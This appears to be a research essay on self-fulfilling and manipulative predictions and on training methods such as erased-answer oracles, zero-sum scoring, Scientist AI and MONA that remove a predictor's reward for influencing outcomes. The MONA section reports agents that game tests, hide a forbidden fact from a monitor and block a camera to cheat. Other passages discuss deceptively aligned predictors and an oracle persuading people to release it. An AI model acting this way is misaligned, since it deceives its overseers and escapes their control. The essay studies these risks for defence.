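The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC rises because the two groups now differ more. The squared error also falls, although the model's forecasts haven't changed. The model therefore seems to work better by both measures, even though its use has caused 20 deaths.

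van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their main results under three conditions. Before the model arrives, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, treatment depends on a single yes-or-no feature of the patient, such as fast or slow growth. The mix of patients stays the same. If doctors reserve treatment for patients with good forecasts, and it harms neither group, the AUC can't fall. But that alone doesn't show whether patients gained or lost. A rise means harm if doctors used to treat everyone, because the new rule has taken away an effective treatment. It means benefit if they used to treat no one. In simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size, harmful rules sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

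A useful model can also appear to get worse. Suppose that 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks, and doctors start giving the high-risk group a drug that lowers its heart attacks to 20. Total heart attacks fall from 50 to 30, but the model's AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.60. A manager who watched only the AUC might withdraw the model.

Checking calibration would catch the radiotherapy error at first. A model is calibrated if, among the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. Here only 20% of the patients with fast tumours survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment had no effect, so a model that helps patients must lose its calibration too. Retraining would hide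 the harm, because the new model would predict 20% for fast tumours and be calibrated again.

The best remedy they suggest is to apply the outcome test directly, with a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen doctors or clinics and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients treated without it. Their proofs don't cover features with many values, or hospitals where doctors already treated some patients and not others, which limits how directly the results apply to real wards.

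Even a trial can fail to detect that acting on a prediction stops people from learning whether it was right. When doctors predict that a patient in a coma will do badly and withdraw life support, the patient dies whether or not the prediction was right. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, focus more on this obstacle to learning than on the familiar worry that the patient might have lived. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from "operative" ones, which change only how the outcome comes about. If the patient would have died just as soon without the prediction, a test that compares outcomes finds no harm, but the doctors still can't find out whether they were right.

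This may harm later patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model for allocating a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors don't offer the machine to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, which rules out people who have had stem-cell transplants. If the technology improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

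### The incentive test

A formal version of the incentive test uses the *instrumental control incentive*, defined by the AI researcher Tom Everitt and his co-authors. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the idea roughly as follows. Suppose an agent could choose its effect on one variable without changing its other effects. If that choice would matter to the agent's objective, the agent has an incentive to control the variable.

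The stadium forecaster has an incentive to control the café's fate, because its total loss would fall from 1.39 to 0.79 if it could give the honest forecast of 50% for the vote and also make the landlord sell.

A diagram of causes and effects can often rule out such incentives. An incentive to control the café requires arrows from the forecast to the café and from the café to the loss. Training on a fixed archive removes the first arrow. Even when both arrows are present, they show only that an incentive is possible. For example, the police software's forecasts affect its later data, but its fitting procedure doesn't reward it for that.

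*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) turns the test into a training method. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning the system should have no incentive to control it, and picks a baseline action. The program then scores each candidate action by its effects along permitted causal paths, while variables on the other paths behave as they would have under the baseline.

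In the stadium example, the delicate part is the café and the baseline is the honest forecast of 50%. When the program scores a forecast of 72%, it counts the usual loss of 0.80 on the vote but calculates the second loss as if the landlord had seen 50%, which gives 0.69. The distorted forecast now has a total loss of 1.49, compared with 1.39 for the honest one, so training no longer favours distortion. The designers need a causal model good enough to simulate what would have happened under the baseline. The method removes only the reward for influencing the landlord, so the café still closes if a forecast influences him for some other reason.

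When we apply the incentive test to the five cases, the two involving pairs of friends fail. The predictor got its low loss by changing where the friends went, and training rewarded it for doing so. Both cases would have passed if the predictor had only adjusted its forecasts towards past outcomes. The test can't distinguish the friends who meet from the friends kept at home, because the predictor's incentive is the same.

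The police software passes, and so does the radiotherapy model, which learned from an archive. The warning passes because it raises the teacher's error. The runner's myopic predictor passes because nothing rewarded it for shaping his habits.

A forecaster may also have an interest that the score doesn't cover. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast probability of rain is too high, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may receive a small kickback if she rents it. This gives him a reason to exaggerate the risk of rain, even though an ordinary scoring rule doesn't. Boutilier adds a payment that offsets the forecaster's interest, which works fully only if the mayor knows that interest. An inner optimiser with a goal of its own would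 be in the forecaster's position, and its developers would know much less about its interests than the mayor knows about the forecaster's.

### Whether an unplanned choice is good enough

Hubinger wrote in reply to Demski that self-fulfilling predictions didn't much concern him as long as the choice among them was non-adversarial, meaning that the predictor was not deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned system behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. A predictor could meet Hubinger's condition and still fail the incentive test.

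This has some merit. A predictor that picked at random among the three forecasts that come true for Anna and Ben would keep them apart a third of the time. A hostile one could keep them apart every time, or only when it mattered most. It could also coordinate its answers to many people to serve some larger goal, which is the kind of danger Hubinger had in mind.

But a third of the time is still often, and blind choices aren't always independent. If a thousand pairs of friends use copies of one predictor that happened to lean towards "home" early in training, all of them stay in. The earlier bank run didn't need a hostile system either. Hubinger's condition seems reasonable for deciding whether a predictor is plotting against its users, but meeting it doesn't show that the predictor's influence is acceptable.

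### The consent test

Research on manipulation mostly uses the word in a sense closer to its everyday meaning, which depends more on what the affected person knows than on the predictor's loss. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation along the axes of incentives, intent, harm and covertness. It focuses on systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. For example, a language model may learn to manipulate people by imitating human-written text.

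*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by its covertness. It adopts a definition of covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of the specific ways a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Persuasion can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, while manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits weaknesses in how people make judgments. If Anna and Ben know that the forecast brings them to the café, they are not manipulated in this sense, though they are still manipulated in the sense used so far, because the predictor chose the forecast to lower its loss.

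The friends who meet pass the consent test. The friends kept at home fail because they wouldn't endorse what happened, even if they understand it exactly. The residents of over-policed districts also fail, because many don't know that patrols shape the records and few would approve if they did. The warned student passes. Her risk really was 80% if she didn't study, so the teacher can explain the whole method without weakening the warning. The inflated forecast for the pill passes the outcome test but probably fails this one, because patients would stop believing the number if they knew it was inflated.

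Knowing about an influence doesn't always help people escape it. A depositor may understand that the newspaper's 90% forecast is causing the bank run, but she should still withdraw her money because the other depositors are withdrawing theirs. Similarly, two friends who each expect the other to stay at home won't go to the café, even if they know why they expect it.

Endorsement is also hard to determine when the influence changes what people want. The runner might have refused to give up most of his evenings with friends before he consulted the predictor, but afterwards he might say that he likes his new life. In Carroll and colleagues' recommender simulation, users whose tastes had shifted would probably have said they were content, although the items they chose had almost no value by their original tastes.

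One response is to ask people how they would like their tastes to change. The runner may have wanted for years to become someone who runs every evening, which would count in the predictor's favour. But a predictor that can change his tastes might change this wish too, so it is safest to ask before the influence begins.

The test must also limit whose consent counts. If a price estimate raises what a house sells for, the seller is pleased but the buyer pays more. Almost no public forecast about a market would pass the test if everyone affected had to agree. But if only the predictor's users count, the runner's friends have no say, even though they lose his company.

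### The authorisation test

To apply this test, we need to know what it means for a predictor to choose an influence. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* reports four conditions under which a system aims at an outcome by taking some action:

- it could have acted differently
- it can recognise the outcome when it happens
- it predicts that the action will lead to the outcome
- the outcome is to its advantage

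The friends' predictor meets all four conditions if it announces the café because it predicts that they will follow the forecast. The police software fails the third because it has no model of how patrols affect records. The conditions help distinguish a system that aims at an effect from one that produces it by accident, though checking the third would require evidence about what the system computes.

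The influence on both pairs of friends fails the authorisation test, because the predictor selected it and the designers asked only for accurate forecasts. The warning passes because the teacher chose it. The police software fails because nobody chose the feedback from patrols to records. The runner's predictor fails for the same reason, unless its developers set out to build habits.

The friends' meeting therefore fails the test, for a reason the friends would find odd. The test is also too permissive, since a news company that deliberately made its readers more predictable would pass. The result can also depend on how we describe the influence. In the radiotherapy case, the hospital chose to withhold treatment from patients with poor forecasts, but it didn't choose to shorten their lives.

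Authorisation matters more for deciding who is responsible for an influence than for deciding whether it is acceptable. When people chose an influence, someone can explain it and can be made to stop. That is useful to know if the influence is harmful, but it doesn't make the influence acceptable.

### Combining the tests

Requiring an influence to pass both the outcome test and the consent test works better than any single test. The outcome test alone agrees with most people's judgment on the four clearer cases. The consent test also rules out the inflated forecast for the pill. The outcome test is still needed to rule out influences that people consent to by mistake. For example, patients with fast-growing tumours might well have agreed to the hospital's rule if their doctors had told them that radiotherapy would not help them.

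Even together, the two tests miss some problems. A family may agree to withdraw life support from a patient who would have died anyway, but the doctors still do not learn whether their prediction was right. Both tests are also slow, since one may need a trial and the other requires asking people.

The incentive test is a weak way to judge present influence, but it helps predict whether an acceptable influence will stay acceptable. Suppose that after a forecast of "café", each friend independently has a 2% chance of forgetting to go, while a forecast of "home" always comes true. The best expected log loss is then about 0.20 for "café" and 0 for "home". A predictor rewarded for its influence may start by forecasting "café", pass every other test except authorisation, and then switch to "home" as training improves it. Without that reward, training would not favour the switch. People can also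 check for the incentive before deployment by looking at how the predictor was trained and selected.

A designer might first use the incentive test to decide how closely to watch a predictor, then use the outcome and consent tests to decide whether to accept its influence. If training rewards that influence, one good trial isn't enough to justify accepting it, because the next version may cause a different outcome that is easier to predict.

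The table gives the results for the five cases as described at the start.

| Case | Outcome | Incentive | Consent | Authorisation | Outcome and consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends who meet | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Friends kept at home | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Predictive policing | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Self-defeating warning | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
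| Person who follows predictions | Depends on what he gave up | Passes | Depends on when someone asks him | Fails, unless developers meant to build habits | Unsettled |

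## Training methods that remove the influence, and what they give up

A developer who worries that an acceptable influence will become harmful can try to stop training from rewarding any influence. Most methods leave the influence itself in place, because people still read the forecasts and act on them. These methods also give up some of the benefits influence can bring.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

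*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. The paper assumes the worst case, in which some answer would persuade people to release the oracle and escaping would earn it the highest possible reward.

In their main design, a random device hides a small share of the answers from everyone, which they call an erasure. In an erasure, an automated system stores the answer, waits for the event and scores the answer. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and the program shuts it down before anyone reads the answer. The reward is

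*I* × S(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule. Nobody reads *o* when *I* is 1, so *o* can't affect *F*, and honesty is again the best policy. The oracle does best by giving the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody sees its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody saw the forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people did see it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from cases where the forecast was hidden. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its published forecasts were still wrong. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast got a forecast of 6 and then earned 7.8. A forecast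 of 10.5 would have come true. Across the 26 companies, such errors give a mean squared error of about 19.

Such a predictor is wrong about what happens once people read its answers, so an investor who wants to know the company's actual profit gets the wrong number. This error is sometimes useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, a 2021 paper on designs of this kind, points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prevent what they predict. Training on hidden forecasts would give the student in the earlier example the 80% warning that makes her study, whereas ordinary training on published forecasts discourages that warning.

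Removing the influence also removes other benefits. Anna and Ben toss coins when they see no forecast, so the predictor gives each combination a 25% chance, and they still meet only half the time. In the pill example, suppose 20% of patients recover if they hear no forecast. The predictor then announces 20%, and 28% recover. If it had announced 33%, 33% would have recovered and the forecast would have been correct.

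Hiding the scored answers keeps a predictor from influencing the outcomes it is scored on through those answers, but a published forecast can still make a later hidden question easier. Suppose people read a distorted forecast of a stadium vote, and a week later the predictor is scored on a hidden answer about a café. If the forecast made the café question easier, a predictor that adds up its rewards over both weeks gains from the distortion. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require each question to be a separate episode, so that the predictor isn't rewarded for making later questions easier. The predictor could still have influence through side channels unless the developers also hide the logs and protect the automated scorer.

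The method is also slow. If one answer in a hundred is erased, collecting 1,000 scored examples takes about 100,000 questions. Scoring also requires an outcome, so a prediction about whether a treatment works can be scored only if doctors try the treatment without anyone having read the answer. And if staff respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle will be predicting an outcome influenced by the second one's answer.

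Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that seem safe. This limits the oracle's ability to persuade people, but its predictions can still be self-fulfilling. For example, naming a stock can raise its price. They recommend this design for questions whose best answer is the same whether or not people hear it. Splitting a long answer between several such oracles is risky, because two harmless messages can combine into a dangerous one.

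### Asking about a world without the predictor

Developers could avoid wasting answers by asking the predictor to imagine that nobody will read its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* does this by erasing answers only in the model the system uses for planning. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the effect on incentives with a diagram of two linked worlds. The reward depends only on the world where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by changing the actual world. A participant in the forum discussion suggested a broader version, in which developers ask how people without access to any AI oracle would most plausibly find a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

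A predictor's answer about an imagined world can't be scored, because nobody observes that world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking such questions but warns that the premise must not contradict what the predictor has learned. A conditional probability is the probability of two things together divided by the probability of the condition. If the condition has probability zero, the division is undefined and any answer fits the training objective equally well, so a hidden goal could determine which answer the predictor gives.

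A predictor trained on years of news about its own forecasts might reach this point if told that it had never existed. "Someone deletes this answer immediately" is a safer premise because it changes much less. If the predictor answers the question as asked, it can't be rewarded for influence through either the present event or later ones. But the wording doesn't guarantee that it will answer as asked, and an inner optimiser with its own goal might ignore the premise. This method gives up much the same benefits as hiding the answers.

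### Making predictors compete

Before deciding, a person can also ask for a conditional forecast for each of her options, like the teacher's two figures for the student. The forecasts stay correct after she hears them if they affect the outcome only through her decision. But a predictor can still give a false forecast for one action to steer her towards another.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates this with two plans. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has 25%. The predictor is scored by log loss, but only on the plan the decision maker chooses. If it forecasts both plans honestly, she chooses A and its expected loss is 0.69. If it says that A has only a 20% chance but is honest about B, she chooses B and its expected loss falls to 0.56.

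Hudson proposes asking at least two predictors and giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others, so the resulting scores always add up to zero. Suppose there are two predictors, both honest about plan B, and the person believes the more favourable forecast for each plan. The last column uses unrounded values.

| Forecasts for plan A | Plan chosen | First predictor's loss | Second predictor's loss | First predictor's net score |
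|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 50% | A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| First says 20%, second says 50% | A | 0.92 | 0.69 | −0.22 |
| Both say 20% | B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |

When both predictors give the same dishonest forecast, the outcome becomes easier to predict, but neither outscores the other. Either could then switch to forecasting 50% and gain 0.22 while its rival loses 0.22, so the shared forecast is unstable. Hudson proves that whenever no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the person chooses the best plan and gets honest forecasts for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to create the same incentive by accident.

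Competition also weakens the cross-instance route, because when a predictor makes the question about the café easier, its rivals gain just as much as it does. Selection removes a manipulator who shares a city with honest forecasters for the same reason.

This depends on the predictors having the same information. Suppose both correctly estimate that plan A has a 50% chance of success, but only the first correctly estimates 45% for plan B, while the second estimates 10%. If the first reports 51% for plan B, the person chooses B. The first predictor's expected loss is then 0.70 and the second's is 1.09, so the slight overstatement gives the first an advantage of 0.40 and leaves the person with the worse plan. The false fault report also worked by causing an event that the competitors didn't predict. A predictor therefore still benefits from a side channel if only it has information about that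 channel.

Hudson tested zero-sum training on small neural networks that forecast eight possible outcomes for eight actions. Networks trained without it became very accurate about the chosen actions, partly by steering the choice, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise. Zero-sum training improved both kinds of accuracy and gave the simulated decision-maker better results. It also reduced steering in networks that had already learned to steer. The competing forecasts came from the same network or from slightly different versions of it, so the experiment provides little evidence about competing forecasters with very different information.

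The method keeps some benefits that hidden scoring loses. For example, Anna and Ben could ask what would happen if they both went to the café, and then choose to go. But the method needs someone who can make the decision and list the options in enough detail. Hudson gives the example of a professor who lists restaurants but not dishes, so a forecast can still influence what she orders. Long lists are manageable, since repeatedly halving a list of 1,000 actions takes about ten comparisons. The method is harder to apply to thousands of depositors reading a newspaper, because they don't make one decision together. Competing predictors also have no incentive to suggest replacing the faulty thermometer, because a new one would help them all equally.

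### Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a larger design called Scientist AI, which is meant to explain the world without having goals in it. One part generates theories that might account for the data, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories. The system trains on a fixed dataset, and training changes only its parameters. It keeps no memory between questions. A second copy checks whether releasing an answer might cause harm but doesn't alter the answer.

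Bengio and colleagues argue that their method favours short theories and that a hidden goal would make a theory longer. Ten extra bits of description make a theory 1,024 times less likely before any data are considered. This would answer Hubinger's worry about simplicity only if a goal does add to the description, and Bengio and colleagues call for more research on whether it does.

LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, has since developed the proposal. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act, and aim to limit the last two while increasing the first. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, state the central requirement more exactly. Training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that neither the objective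 nor the selection of later predictors depends on what happened when people used earlier answers. This rules out the outer procedure in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. It would also forbid a company from keeping whichever version had the best record in live markets, which may be the hardest part to accept.

Training of this kind stops the system from earning reward through any of the three routes, but its answers still affect people. The design therefore adds a guardrail that compares the probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it stays silent. The comparison uses log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose a bank run has a 10% chance if the newspaper publishes nothing. If publishing the forecast of 90% would make a run 90% likely, the log-odds would rise by about 4.4, and the guardrail would withhold the forecast at any threshold below that. Publishing the forecast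 of 10% would leave the odds unchanged. Silence can also affect the outcome, since depositors who learned that the system had refused to answer might run anyway.

The evidence so far is mainly a theorem. A predictor is dangerous in the 2026 paper's sense only if it underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If such predictors are rare at the start of training, and training gives no signal that favours them, it is unlikely to produce one. A single self-fulfilling forecast needs no such coordination, so the theorem offers little protection against the bank run. The paper also excludes misuse and honest mistakes, and it measures safety by what the available data imply, which may miss a real danger. It sets requirements for separating "someone claimed this" from "this is true" in the training data but doesn't give a finished algorithm.

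LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but describes this result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. It proposes experiments to test those assumptions. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics doubt the design would be as technically solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. They had also objected that customers want agents. Bengio now believes he can build an agent around the same predictor, but the 2026 safety proof does not cover such agents. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

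The design keeps a version of the mango example, in which a separate program proposes experiments that would reduce uncertainty and people decide whether to run them. But training can't reinforce a warning because it saved lives, or a forecast because it brought two friends together. Any choice of predictions for their effects has to be made by the code around the predictor or by the people who use it.

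### Approving one step at a time

MONA, which combines short-sighted optimisation with an overseer's far-sighted approval, applies to systems that act in several steps. It removes the reward for using one step to make a later one easier. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments:

- *Writing tests:* a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. The MONA models earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
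- *Hiding a fact:* a model rewrote a case file without one forbidden fact, then made a decision using only the rewritten file. Ordinary training taught it to encode the fact in ways that a monitor missed. MONA didn't.
- *Blocking a camera:* a simulated agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw this. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in a second box. The MONA agent pushed in one.

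These tasks were small, and the experimenters designed them to make cheating possible. In the camera task, noisier approval meant the agent had to look further ahead to do the job, which made it more likely to cheat. In the second task, when approval came from letting a fixed model finish the task and scoring the result, the forbidden fact started to affect decisions again. To avoid this, the overseer has to judge whether a step seems good without waiting to see how it turns out.

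MONA removes a predictor's cross-instance route of influence but, like other forms of myopia, not the within-instance route, because it doesn't prevent cheating in a single step. A system may also learn to manipulate the overseer. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that plans to write a novel full of propaganda for AI. Reading the novel may persuade the overseer, but reading less of it leaves the overseer with less information for judging its effects.

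MONA preserves several of the benefits that absolute myopia gives up. An overseer can approve a clarifying question about the strike or the repair of a thermometer, because the later benefit is easy to see. But MONA gives up good ideas that nobody can recognise in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems then available, because people could probably still detect and correct their cheating.

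### Whether to remove influence or judge it

One reason to remove influence from training is that the score can't separate good effects from bad ones. A forecast that leads friends to meet can score as well as one that keeps them at home. Developers who reward both kinds of effect must check every new version, and a capable predictor may find effects that nobody thought to check. Confirming that training used only an archive or hidden answers is much easier than tracing how a predictor's forecasts affected a million readers.

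Published forecasts still have effects, whatever the training method. The companies in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment earned 30% more because people read forecasts from a predictor that had never been rewarded for raising profits. Someone has to decide whether to publish a forecast, and that decision should take its effects into account. People who judge influence openly can also choose the forecast with the better effects, such as the more reassuring of two honest forecasts about a bank, while the training methods leave that choice to chance.

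But judging an influence requires an estimate of what publishing the prediction will do, and the predictor itself may be the best source of that estimate. If training has rewarded the predictor for its influence, it has an incentive to bias the estimate. This is a strong reason to remove the reward first and judge the influence afterwards. The guardrail in Scientist AI works this way, and Hudson's method is similar, since a person chooses among outcomes that the predictors have no incentive to favor.

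A predictor trained only on hidden answers has no data on how people react to published ones, so it may be unable to predict what an announcement would cause. To collect that data, developers could have people or a random device vary the announcements, then record what follows. A weather service could reasonably compare several wordings of a flood warning this way, but few people would let a newspaper do the same with forecasts of a bank run.
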